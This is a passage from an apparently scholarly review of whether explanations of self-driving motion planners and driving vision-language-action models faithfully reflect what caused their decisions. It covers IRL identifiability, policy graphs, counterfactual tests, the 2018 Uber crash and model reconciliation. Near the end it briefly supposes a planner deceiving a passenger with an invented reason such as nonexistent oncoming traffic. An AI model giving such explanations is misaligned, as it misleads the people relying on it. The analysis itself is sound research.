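Ye and colleagues also compared the predicted pressures with the risks that followed in simulation, over the next two seconds for collisions and the next eight for most other risks. The average rank correlation was 0.18 to 0.21. When they shuffled each scene's pressures in time as a control, the correlations fell to about zero, so the timing of the pressures contains information about danger. In the tenth of moments with the highest predicted collision pressure, a collision followed about 1.6 times as often as usual.

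This could make the pressures a useful warning, but the control can't show that the rules influenced the choice. Shuffling a barometer's readings would also stop them from matching the rain, even though barometers don't cause rain. We should also expect some correlation because the car roughly follows its plan, so it tends to drive close to the edge of the lane after planning a path close to the edge. Ye and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanations for being weakly connected to how a planner works, but they leave tests that intervene on their own planner to future work.

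### Working out objectives from behaviour

An observer who can't inspect the planner might try to infer its objectives from how the car drives. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that many sets of objectives fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, an objective that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good.

The example with three ways past a cyclist has the same problem. The planner chose candidate C with weights of 4 on clearance, 2 on speed and 1 on lateral acceleration. But C has the lowest clearance cost, so weights of 1, 0 and 0 also select it, and an observer could conclude that the planner ignores speed. Weights of 1, 0 and 5 select C as well, which would make lateral acceleration look far more important than clearance.

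Ng and Russell suggest preferring objectives under which the observed choice beats the alternatives by a wide margin. In the cyclist case, this rule gives the wrong answer. If the weights must sum to 1, the margin is widest with about 0.46 on clearance, 0.54 on lateral acceleration and 0 on speed.

More observations help if they involve different trade-offs. Suppose the observer knows that the weights on clearance and lateral acceleration are 4 and 1. The choice of C then shows only that the weight on speed is below about 2.4. Later, the car can pass another cyclist at 1.9 metres and 6 m/s or at 1.8 metres and 8 m/s, with the same lateral acceleration. It takes the faster option, which raises the weighted clearance penalty by 0.2 and lowers the speed penalty by 0.2 times the speed weight. The speed weight must therefore be above 1, which repeated observations of the first choice would not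 have shown.

In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a more general result about agents that choose better actions more often but not always. Many different rewards could explain such an agent's behaviour in one environment, even if that behaviour is completely known, but its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

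These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns objectives into choices. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show that without this assumption, preferring the simpler account doesn't settle whether a planner minimizes a cost or maximizes the negative of that cost, because both planners behave exactly alike.

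This problem arises in practice for motion planners because their search can miss candidates. Suppose the planner never generates C and drives A instead. An observer who knows the other two weights and assumes the planner compared all three candidates will infer a speed weight above 2.4, although the actual weight is still 2.

### Policy graphs and simulated alternatives

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) infer intentions instead of weights. They use 830 recordings of about 20 seconds each from the driving dataset nuScenes. They reduce every moment to eleven features, such as a speed range and whether a pedestrian is in front, and label the car's action, such as braking or turning left. The resulting policy graph records how often each action led from one situation to another.

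Montese and colleagues then write a list of "desires" by hand. Each desire consists of a situation and the actions that fulfil it. For example, the car fulfils the desire to let a pedestrian cross by braking or stopping when a crosswalk and a pedestrian are in front of it. The intention is the probability, according to the graph, that the car will reach such a situation and take one of those actions. If this probability is at least 0.5, the method attributes the intention to the car.

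The method could attribute some intention 75.7% of the time, which Montese and colleagues call interpretability, and the car then fulfilled that intention with a probability of 92.0%, which they call reliability. These measure how much of the driving the list of intentions covers and how well it predicts what the car does next, which is useful for finding unusual behaviour. But lane keeping is by far the most common intention, and it can't explain why the car slowed, because going straight, accelerating and braking all fulfil it.

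In one scene, another vehicle cuts in without signalling and the car brakes. The method's explanation is that the car would brake there to further a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues recognize that this explanation is poor and suggest that their list lacks a desire such as avoiding obstacles. Even if they added one, the method's reasons would still always come from a list that people wrote without looking inside the planner.

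*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) treats the nuScenes recordings as human driving. If that is right, the graph yielded intentions for 75.7% of the driving even though there was no motion planner to explain.

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, take a different approach with their method CEMA, which simulates what else could have happened. They apply it to IGP2, a planner that predicts where other cars are heading and searches through possible manoeuvres. In one scenario, a car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car changes lanes. CEMA explains the lane change as follows:

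1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways the scene could continue, varying what the other vehicles do. The self-driving car changes lanes in some of them.
3. To find the objective, it averages each part of the planner's reward, such as travel time or jerk, over the simulations with a lane change and subtracts the average over those without.
4. To find the cause in the traffic, it fits a statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did.

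CEMA's answer is that changing lanes reduces the time to the goal, because the other car is slower and is decelerating.

Policy graphs require no knowledge of the planner's reward function, which Montese and colleagues consider an advantage. CEMA needs that knowledge and a program that can simulate the scene, but it can examine situations that nobody recorded. When the simulation uses the real planner, the results are evidence about that planner. CEMA can instead use a model trained on recordings, but then its explanations are about the model.

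Even with the real planner, comparing rewards doesn't establish the difference claim. Changing lanes may both save time and make the ride smoother, so the planner might have changed lanes even without the time objective. CEMA doesn't test this by removing the objective. It also ranks the differences by their numerical size, each in its own unit. If a lane change saves 1.2 seconds and lowers jerk by 0.3 m/s³, time ranks first. If time is measured in minutes, the saving is 0.02 and jerk ranks first, although the planner's decision is the same.

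The main causes CEMA found matched expert explanations from the paper that introduced IGP2, and it still found them with 20 vehicles in the scene. This is good evidence that it picks out sensible causes. In a study with 200 people, which tested plausibility rather than faithfulness, participants rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other participants, and they trusted self-driving cars slightly more after seeing explanations.

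### A language model that sets the weights

Language models can turn objectives into ordinary sentences. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) presents a system in which such sentences accompany a real change to the planner. When a passenger says she feels dizzy, a language model chooses new values from 1 to 10 for six cost weights and can also change the target speed. It then describes the change in everyday words. The car adopts the new weights only after the passenger approves the description.

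The description for the dizzy passenger promises gentler turns and no sudden acceleration or braking. Here are some of the weights, with measurements from a simulated merge, compared with those after she says she feels better:

| | Dizzy | Feeling better |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on keeping to the target speed | 5 | 7 |
| Weight on limiting acceleration | 7 | 5 |
| Weight on steering slowly | 7 | 5 |
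| Weight on collision risk | 5 | 5 |
| Average acceleration (m/s²) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Average steering rate (rad/s) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 3.33 | 3.50 |

The description matches the weights but not the measured driving. With the settings for a dizzy passenger, the car was slower but accelerated and steered slightly more sharply. An accurate description of the weights can therefore mispredict the ride. The differences are small and come from a single traffic scenario, so they don't show that the system generally makes dizzy passengers feel worse.

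The description also leaves out a trade-off. Collision risk has the same weight in both columns, but smooth acceleration has more weight when the passenger is dizzy, so collision risk counts for less relative to it. A separate, fixed penalty still discourages trajectories whose collision probability exceeds a set threshold. The passenger sees neither the weights nor the penalty, so she can check only whether the description matches what she wants. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that they don't solve the problem of unfaithful explanations from language models. They rely on the passenger to ask for further changes during the drive.

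### Does written reasoning determine the trajectory?

Some newer vision-language-action models for driving take in camera images, write a reason such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian", and then compute a trajectory. Because the text comes first, it could influence the trajectory, and several groups have tested whether it does.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compares models trained with different information. Leaving out the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, but leaving out data about the car's own motion and its route lowered them a lot. This suggests that learning to write reasons doesn't help a model plan much. The comparison can't show whether a given model's trajectory depends on the reasons it writes.

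To test that, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, kept four models fixed and edited their text. They replaced the stated decision with a different one, for example "nudge left" instead of "nudge right", and measured how far the trajectory moved. From this they subtracted the movement caused by a mere paraphrase. For scale, they also blanked the camera images. These are the average shifts in metres:

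| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |

The results for ORION come from a different set of recordings. Removing the text affects ORION and AutoVLA more than changing the decision it contains. Alpamayo-1.5 is the most sensitive to the text's content, but rewriting the decision still moves its trajectory only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras. Deleting its text has hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. False reasons can therefore change this model's trajectory, but on average it plans almost the same trajectory without any reasons.

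A model that ignores text describing the road as clear when the camera shows a pedestrian is driving well, so a weak response to false text may not be a fault. In that case, however, the images produce the trajectory, and the text is at best an accurate description of the images.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text describes the model's own trajectory. When AutoVLA's text specified going left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The test may wrongly count some small manoeuvres as mismatches, because a car that moves half a metre to the left in a long right-hand bend still ends up on the right. AutoVLA's statements match its driving well even though changing them has little effect on it, possibly because the images and route instructions produce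 both.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues edited objects out of the camera images. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had output text about nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The text did stop mentioning removed objects, so it responded to the images. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often the trajectory didn't follow the new text.

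Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models causal questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to trajectory error, with a correlation of −0.1 across the models. This is weaker evidence than results from editing the text, because each model could be following its own mistaken reasoning.

They also replaced the reasoning of several models in a single scene, and Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory didn't change. But its trajectory did respond to rewritten decisions over the hundreds of scenes that Manalu and colleagues used, so the single scene isn't typical of the model's behavior.

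### Rudin's case against explaining from outside

Rudin (2019) objects to this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that if an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when.

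An explanation that matches a system's outputs can also be unfaithful, because it may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores and found that this model depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS itself may not use race, since race is correlated with age and criminal history. An observer who concludes from candidate C that a planner ignores speed makes the same kind of mistake.

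Rudin proposes building models that people can follow instead, and she disputes that this usually reduces accuracy. Look's results with textbook planners give her some support. But a design that looks interpretable, such as the Neural Motion Planner's boxes or CW-Net's concept scores, can also mislead.

Her first argument also applies only to explanations that imitate the whole planner, not to a single claim that someone has checked by running the planner again. A claim such as "Without the clearance term, the car would have driven straight on" can be exactly true of a planner even though it leaves out nearly everything the planner computes.

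*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends even the imitations by comparing them to idealized models in science, which misrepresent their subject and still help people understand it. A physicist can learn a lot from a model of a falling ball that leaves out air resistance, because she knows that the model suits a steel ball and fails for a feather. Ye and colleagues' tests don't identify the scenes in which a high rule pressure matches a rule's influence on the trajectory, so a safety driver couldn't tell when to rely on the pressures.

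## What is lost when a decision is described at a higher level

In Fleisher's example, a physicist ignores air resistance and still understands how a steel ball falls. Zheng and colleagues, in their position paper, hope to make planners explainable in a similar way, through what they call "explainability through abstraction". An abstraction is a description that treats situations that differ in detail as the same. Every explanation in words does this to some extent, since "the car slowed for the cyclist" fits thousands of slightly different trajectories. The omitted detail matters when it could have changed the decision.

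### A racing planner with four moves

Their example is a planner for races between two cars. *Game-theoretic Objective Space Planning* (Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) describes it in full. At the lower level, it is an ordinary weighted-sum planner whose candidates lead to points around an ideal racing line.

The seven cost terms cover the path's sharpest curvature, its length, its difference from the previous trajectory, its distance from the racing line, collision with the opponent, low speed, and high speed in tight curves. Eight numbers determine how the car drives, one for each term and one that scales the car's overall speed.

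The higher level replaces these eight numbers with two scores for each eight-second stretch of racing. Aggressiveness is the car's lead over its opponent at the end. Restraint is the average time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the nearest thing in its way at its present speed. (The printed formula for restraint has a minus sign that would give safer drivers lower scores. This contradicts the text and is probably a slip.)

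Before any race, a search program tests many combinations of the eight settings. It runs each combination in 120 short races against different opponents on different parts of the track, then averages its scores for aggressiveness and restraint. These two averages give the combination's position on a map. The planner keeps the combinations that no other beats on both scores, along with some that come close.

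A race lasts 40 seconds. The car spends the first eight seconds observing its opponent and then makes a move on the map every eight seconds. It can move up or down by a fixed distance on either axis, which gives it four possible moves. The planner looks up the stored settings nearest to the new point, and the car drives with those settings until the next move.

A neural network predicts the counterfactual regret of each move, which is roughly how much better the car would do with that move than with its usual mix of moves, and the planner takes the move with the highest value. If the four moves would lead to final leads of 3, −1, 0 and 2 metres, and the car would otherwise pick one at random, its average lead would be 1 metre. The regrets would then be 2, −2, −1 and 1, and the planner would take the first move. The network was trained on 1,638,400 simulated races in which the two cars tried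 every combination of moves.

"The car became more aggressive" therefore describes a choice the planner makes between more and less aggressiveness, which changes how the car drives. A faithful explanation of the move is that the network predicted a better result from it than from the other three.

### What the races show about completeness

Zheng and colleagues claim that the two scores make the planner easier to interpret without any loss of completeness (accuracy about how the system works). But they also write that the map records only the outcome of each episode, not the whole decision-making process, so the description does lose some completeness.

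They may be treating good performance as completeness, as they did with controllers, and their evidence is mostly about winning races. The table gives the average share of races won by cars with fixed settings and by cars that change their settings with the regret network. Each percentage comes from 4,000 simulated races. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the network had no effect.

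| Opponent | Track | Fixed settings | With regret network | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized fixed settings | seen | 51.5% | 56.9% | 0.014 |
| Random settings | seen | 62.4% | 67.0% | 0.004 |
| Unfamiliar planner | seen | 58.6% | 59.7% | 0.086 |
| Optimized fixed settings | new | 55.3% | 62.8% | 0.012 |
| Random settings | new | 62.5% | 73.8% | 0.003 |
| Unfamiliar planner | new | 55.6% | 56.5% | 0.147 |

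The network seems to help against the first two kinds of opponent. The position paper also claims a significant improvement that carries over to unseen opponents in an unseen environment, but the last row doesn't support this, because an improvement of 0.9 percentage points (p = 0.147) could easily be chance.

The full paper also acknowledges that cars with fixed settings won 55.3% of the time against their own kind on the new track, when they should win about half. That deviation is about as large as several of the improvements. The opponents also never changed their settings during a race, so they were easier to exploit than a real rival would be.

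More importantly, these races don't test the abstraction, because both columns use the same weighted-sum planner with settings from the same search. The comparison shows only that changing settings during a race helps. To find out what is lost by using the two scores, someone would have to train a planner that chooses all eight settings directly and race it against this one.

*Game-theoretic Objective Space Planning* compares its weighted-sum planner with controllers that choose steering directly, in a test where each car had to complete two laps alone. The planner succeeded every time, while one learned controller succeeded in 30% of attempts on the track where it had trained and another never did. But the planner had a precomputed racing line, whereas the controllers worked from lidar readings. The planner also made no moves on the map in this test. Its faster laps are unsurprising because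 the better controller always drove at 5 m/s.

The remaining evidence is a few example races. Four of them show the moves on the map over a whole race, and the planner won all four. In two, the car became steadily more aggressive against a cautious opponent. In the other two, it stayed restrained against an aggressive opponent until it had a chance to overtake.

We don't know whether the planner made the same moves in the races it lost, though this description sounds like sensible racing. The word "opportunity" is also doubtful, because the network's only inputs are the two cars' positions on the map and the moves made so far. It has no view of the track, so an opening at the next bend could affect its choice only through those inputs. A passenger told that the car had waited for an opening would imagine a quite different process.

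### What the two scores leave out

Restraint is an average, so it can hide the moment an investigator cares about most. Suppose one driver keeps the time to collision at 4 seconds for eight seconds. Another keeps it at 4.5 seconds for seven seconds, then lets it fall to 0.5 seconds for the last one. The second driver's average is (7 × 4.5 + 0.5)/8 = 4 seconds, so both drivers have the same restraint, although the second nearly crashed.

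Aggressiveness covers crashing as well as being in front. During the search for good settings, the program raised a car's aggressiveness score by 10% if the car overtook its opponent, and by the same amount if it crashed into the opponent. More aggressive settings led to more overtaking but also more crashes.

The scoring of the training races could make this worse. A car's result is its final lead, or a negative number if it loses, but a collision ends the race and gives both cars zero, so a crash counts as better than a defeat. Suppose a restrained car would lose by 4 metres, while an aggressive one would have a 20% chance of winning by 2 metres and an 80% chance of crashing. The aggressive car's expected result is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4, which is higher than the restrained car's −4.

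A planner with accurate predictions would make that move. "It became more aggressive in order to win" would then be a poor explanation, because the move's predicted value is higher mainly because it ends the race before the car can lose. The paper doesn't report how often cars crashed in the head-to-head races, so we can't tell whether this happened often. After a crash like this one, the two scores would be easy to understand but would lead an investigator away from the scoring rule.

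### Which situations can share a description

Planning researchers have studied a similar problem, which they call state abstraction. Their aim is to make planning easier by reducing the number of situations a planner has to consider. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) brought the existing rules for merging situations into one scheme in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types of abstraction from that scheme.

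*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives a strict rule. Two situations s₁ and s₂ can share a description only if every action a earns the same reward in both,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged situations. An explanation of a single decision can get by with less. It can merge two situations if the planner makes the same choice in both.

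Suppose a car is about to pass a parked car whose corner sticks out into the road. The moving car would be 1 metre from the corner for 0.1 seconds and at least 2 metres away the rest of the time. Further on, it would drive 1 metre from a cyclist for 3 seconds. The minimum clearance is 1 metre in both cases. The planner adds an obstacle cost of 0.5 per second at this distance, and a cost of 0.4 for slowing down to avoid the close pass.

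| | Time at 1 metre | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of slowing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 0.1 s | 0.05 | 0.4 | keep speed |
| Cyclist | 3 s | 1.5 | 0.4 | slow down |

The explanation "it slowed because it would have come within a metre" applies to both situations, but the planner makes different choices in them. A passenger who believed this explanation would expect the car to slow for the parked car as well. "It slowed because it would have been within a metre for three seconds" would not create that false expectation.

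But if the planner counted only the moment when the car is closest to the obstacle, the obstacle cost would be 0.5 and the car would slow down in both cases. The first explanation would then leave out nothing that affected the decision. So to tell whether an abstraction is safe, we have to know how the planner computes clearance as well as what the explanation says.

Under the strict rule, the two situations would count as different even then, because a cyclist may swerve and a parked car won't. If the planner's predictions don't account for swerving, that difference is irrelevant to this decision, but it would be very relevant to an engineer who wanted to know whether the planner was safe.

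### How much rounding a decision can take

Hardly any two situations on a real road are exactly alike, so a rule that merges only identical ones would merge almost nothing. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies what happens when a planner merges situations that are merely similar.

For a planner that picks the candidate with the lowest total, we can work out how much detail an explanation can drop without changing which candidate wins. Suppose a rougher description changes each candidate's total by at most e. At worst, the winner's total rises by e and the runner-up's falls by e, so the winner still has the lowest total if it was originally more than 2e below the runner-up.

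In the earlier example of three ways past a cyclist, candidate C, which passed at 1.8 metres, beat A, which passed at 1.5 metres, by only 0.15 points. C is certain to stay ahead only if the error in each score is below 0.075 points. In that planner, each metre of clearance below 2 metres is worth 2 points, so 0.075 points corresponds to less than 4 centimetres of clearance.

If we round the distances to whole metres, both options pass the cyclist at 2 metres and neither has a clearance cost. The totals become 1.15 for C and 0.70 for A, so A has the lower total. Anyone who heard that both options left "about two metres" would conclude that the planner had made a mistake in choosing C.

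C's advantage over candidate B, which drove straight past at full speed, was 1.05. Rounding to the nearest half metre changes each distance by at most 25 centimetres and each total by at most 0.5, so the gap can shrink by at most 1 and C must stay ahead. The same description can therefore be detailed enough for a passenger who expected B but too rough for one who expected A.

### When a change at one level matches a change at the other

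People also use explanations to decide what to change. An engineer who reads that a car lacked restraint will want to increase its restraint, which only makes sense if something in the planner corresponds to that change.

Work on causal abstraction deals with this requirement. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define when a simple model of causes and effects correctly summarizes a more detailed one. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, apply the idea to the numbers inside a network. Here is the requirement for the racing planner:

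| | Before | | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High level** | low restraint | raise restraint → | longer time to collision |
| | ↑ describe | | ↑ describe |
| **Low level** | eight settings | change the settings → | the path the car drives |

We can test a description of a planner by its objectives by changing the planner's settings. We let the car drive with the new settings and describe the result in terms of those objectives. Separately, we use the simpler, objective-based model to predict the effect of the change. If the prediction matches the observed result for every change we care about, the simpler model is a good summary of the planner.

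The racing planner meets part of this requirement by design. Many changes to its eight settings might count as raising restraint, such as lowering the overall speed or increasing the penalty for a collision. But the planner looks up one stored combination of settings for each point on the map, so every move on the map corresponds to a definite change in the settings.

The lookup can still cause a mismatch. The number of stored combinations is limited, so the nearest one may not lie exactly where the move should end. A move meant to raise only aggressiveness may therefore also change restraint.

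The effect of a move is less certain, because the scores on the map are averages. Suppose one combination of settings gained 1 metre on the opponent in all 120 trial races. Another gained 2 metres in 90 of them and lost 1 metre in the other 30, for an average gain of (180 − 30)/120 = 1.25 metres. Switching from the first to the second counts as becoming more aggressive, even though it would have left the car 2 metres further back in a quarter of the races.

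It would be accurate to say that the planner switched to settings that usually gain more ground. Saying that it gained ground in a particular race because it became more aggressive would require a comparison with the old settings in the same race, and *Game-theoretic Objective Space Planning* reports no such comparison.

An engineer also can't tell from the names of the scores how the car will achieve them. In one of the paper's illustrations, a lower penalty for leaving the racing line lets the car keep its speed and go around its opponent, while a higher penalty makes it slow down and follow. The car that overtakes may seem bolder toward its opponent only because it is freer to leave the line.

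### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. Knowing that its software was meant to avoid collisions would not have helped the investigators, so the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report had to go into much more detail.

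According to the report, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going.

The loss of this history matters because a single position doesn't show movement. Suppose someone is crossing a road at 1.4 m/s. From two positions half a second and 0.7 metres apart, a program can calculate her speed and predict that she will be 4.2 metres further across in three seconds. If it discards the first position and treats her as stationary, its prediction will be 4.2 metres off, and even a planner that gives heavy weight to clearance will keep clear of the wrong place.

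The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's developers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because they were worried about false alarms. During the delay, the system held back braking while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. At just over 40 mph, a car travels about 18 metres in that second. The system began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

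Someone who knew only the goal of avoiding collisions could not have worked out any of this. A car that kept the tracking history and braked without a delay could have had the same goal, so the description does not distinguish between two systems that would have acted differently on that road. It also does not help an engineer prevent another crash, because putting more weight on avoiding collisions would neither restore the lost history nor remove the delay.

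More detail about the planner's objectives wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the lost history affected the planner's inputs and the delay held back its response. Even a full account of the software would not explain the whole crash. The Safety Board identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticized Uber's safety procedures.

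### The case for leaving detail out

A passenger still doesn't need a crash report every time the car slows down. Fox and colleagues argue that she usually doesn't need the algorithm's steps either. For example, many planners choose actions by estimating the distance to the goal in a simplified version of the problem. Those estimates are of no use to people who don't work on planners, even when explained in plain words.

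They also warn against the opposite mistake of giving an explanation that is too general. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of almost any action, so it doesn't explain why the planner chose a particular one. For a car, "to avoid a collision" is often just as uninformative.

According to Fox and colleagues, the questioner wants knowledge that she lacks and believes the system has. In one of their examples, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network has to stay within its temperature limits at the evening peak, when demand will be too high to rearrange the flows. An engineer who didn't know this needs to be told how the afternoon change is connected to the evening peak. She doesn't need the search steps, and she already knows that the network is supposed to supply electricity.

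Telling spectators that the racing planner "switched to more aggressive settings" gives them useful information, whereas a list of changes to eight settings would mean little to most of them, but an engineer who has to repair the planner needs that list.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a method. The method uses two models of the task, the planner's and the listener's. When a plan is best in the planner's model but not in the listener's, it looks for the smallest set of corrections to the listener's model that makes the plan best there too.

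In one example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, because otherwise it may topple over. The human doesn't know this and sees no reason to tuck in the arm. The human needs only one correction, which is that moving requires a tucked arm.

The method would also work well for the earlier passenger who asked why the car didn't cross the solid centre line to pass the cyclist. The only correction she needs is the rule against crossing that line, and she can understand the decision without hearing about any weights.

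Such a short explanation may no longer justify the plan once the listener learns more. If the human in the robot example later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again because it has no separate step for lowering it, unless she also knows that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also look for longer explanations that remain valid whatever other corrections the listener receives. They compare the choice between shorter and longer explanations to the way doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors.

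Researchers tested the method by deleting random parts of a planner's model to represent a person's mistaken beliefs. When the two models had ten differences, the explanation needed two or three corrections in a block-stacking task and one or two in a rover task. In a delivery task with only five differences, it needed four or all five, so leaving out detail isn't always possible.

These experiments involved no human listeners. The method assumes that the planner has an accurate copy of the listener's model and that the listener can work out the best plan from it. A car has no such copy for a passenger it has just picked up. The search can also be slow, taking between 48 seconds and almost two hours on block-stacking problems with ten differences.

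The method also assumes that the plan is the best one in the planner's model, which may not hold for motion planners. In the earlier example of the box in the road, the solver settled on the worse side because of its starting guess, so no true correction about costs or rules could make that side look best.

Even when the plan is the best one, a minimal explanation can leave out a reason that matters. Suppose the car stays behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and oncoming traffic, either of which would be enough to rule out overtaking. The passenger knows about neither. The explanation needs to include only one, and it might include only the line. She will then expect that the car would overtake if the line were broken, but it would still stay behind because of the traffic. The explanation makes the decision look right to her, but she can't learn from it what would have changed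 the decision.

Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the planner's own model. They point out that without this requirement, a planner could deceive people with explanations that contradict its model. For example, "there was a car coming the other way" would make slowing down look like the best choice even if there were no oncoming traffic, and a passenger looking at her phone would have no reason to doubt it.

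## How to test whether the named objectives made the decision

Unlike a passenger who was looking at her phone, an engineer with the planner's log can check whether a car was coming the other way. She can also load the scene exactly as the planner received it, change one thing, run the planner again and compare the two trajectories. What she can conclude depends on what she changes. She can test the score claim without running the planner again, by measuring how close the passenger's car came to the cyclist. The difference claim and the process claim take more work to test.

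### Removing a cost term

The most direct way to test the difference claim is to delete the named objective. These are the totals for the three ways past a cyclist, with one term missing each time:

| Term removed | A (swings out) | B (drives straight past) | C (slows down) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.55 | C |
| Clearance | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.15 | B |
| Speed | 1.50 | 2.60 | 0.65 | C |
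| Lateral acceleration | 1.20 | 2.40 | 1.30 | A |

Without the clearance term, the car would have driven straight past at full speed, so the explanation "it slowed to keep clear of the cyclist" passes the test. But the lateral acceleration term passes too, because without it the car would have swung out at 9 m/s. An explanation that mentions only clearance leaves out a term that was just as necessary.

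Deleting the speed objective doesn't change the planner's choice, which refutes the claim that speed made the difference. It doesn't refute the process claim, because the planner did add a speed cost to every total. That cost counted against C, since C's lead over A grows from 0.15 to 0.85 without it.

Deletion also compares the planner with a strange one that ignores clearance. If the engineer instead lowers the clearance weight gradually from 4, the planner chooses C until the weight reaches 3, then A until about 1.4, and B below that. So if clearance had counted a little less, the car would have swung out, not driven straight past.

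Changing a weight can test the process claim too, if the log contains the totals. If the planner adds up its terms, raising the clearance weight from 4 to 5 should add 0.25 to A's cost, 0.60 to B's and 0.10 to C's. If C's cost instead stays at 0.90, the planner may be using only the largest weighted term, like the planners that Wilde and colleagues studied. You couldn't tell this from the choice alone, because C wins under both rules.

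Some planners have no term to delete. In the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner, the rule costs shaped the network during training, so an engineer would have to train a second network without the rule, which would be a different planner. Deleting a term can also mislead when a solver works by improving a starting guess, because deleting it may only free the solver from a local minimum, as the new weight did in the example of the box in the road.

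### When two terms can stand in for each other

Suppose a planner penalizes low clearance, predicted collision risk and lost time. If the car passes a cyclist without slowing, it gets a penalty of 1.0 for clearance and 1.0 for collision risk. If it slows down, it gets a penalty of 0.8 for lost time. The totals are 2.0 and 0.8, so the car slows.

If the engineer deletes the clearance term, keeping speed still has a cost of 1.0 and the car still slows. The same happens if she deletes only the collision risk term. The car keeps its speed when she deletes both, so she would miss their effect if she tested one term at a time.

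Each single result is correct, because the planner would still have slowed without that one term. But this doesn't mean that staying away from the cyclist played no part. The difference claim is true of the two terms together, so the explanation should name them together.

To find such pairs, the engineer has to delete terms in combination. FrenetiX has thirteen terms, which make 78 pairs and 8,192 possible combinations. If the log holds a table of costs for a fixed set of candidates, the engineer can test every combination with arithmetic alone. If each combination needs a new 50-millisecond search, testing them all takes about seven minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for a car that has to answer its passenger.

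### Finding the constraints that ruled something out

The same approach works for hard constraints. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) uses it to explain the schedules of Earth-imaging satellites. When an operator asks why the scheduler rejected a request, the method forces that request into the schedule. If no valid schedule can include it, the method removes the constraints one at a time, restoring a constraint only if its removal makes a valid schedule possible. The constraints that remain form a certificate, which anyone can check against the scheduler's model. If a valid schedule does exist, the method reports which other requests would be displaced and how much value the schedule would lose.

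Khan sets three requirements for these explanations:

- Soundness: every cited constraint belongs to the model, the cited constraints together make the request impossible, and each of them is necessary for that.
- Minimality: no smaller selection of the cited constraints would be enough.
- Completeness: the explanation covers all the necessary conditions, so that the cited constraints are jointly sufficient to rule out the request.

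In this form, soundness already includes most of the other two.

The test case has three radar satellites, ten requests and one ground station, in Svalbard. Two satellites never come within range of the station, so they can't send their images down. The third can, but it starts with 1.6 GB of free storage and each image needs 1.8 GB. The scheduler accepted one request, rejected two in favour of more valuable ones, and could not fit in the other seven.

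The certificates for those seven requests listed 15 constraints, and all 15 passed the soundness checks. Khan then repaired the constraints listed in each certificate, for example by adding storage or a contact with a ground station, and all seven requests became possible. Eight random seeds produced identical certificates.

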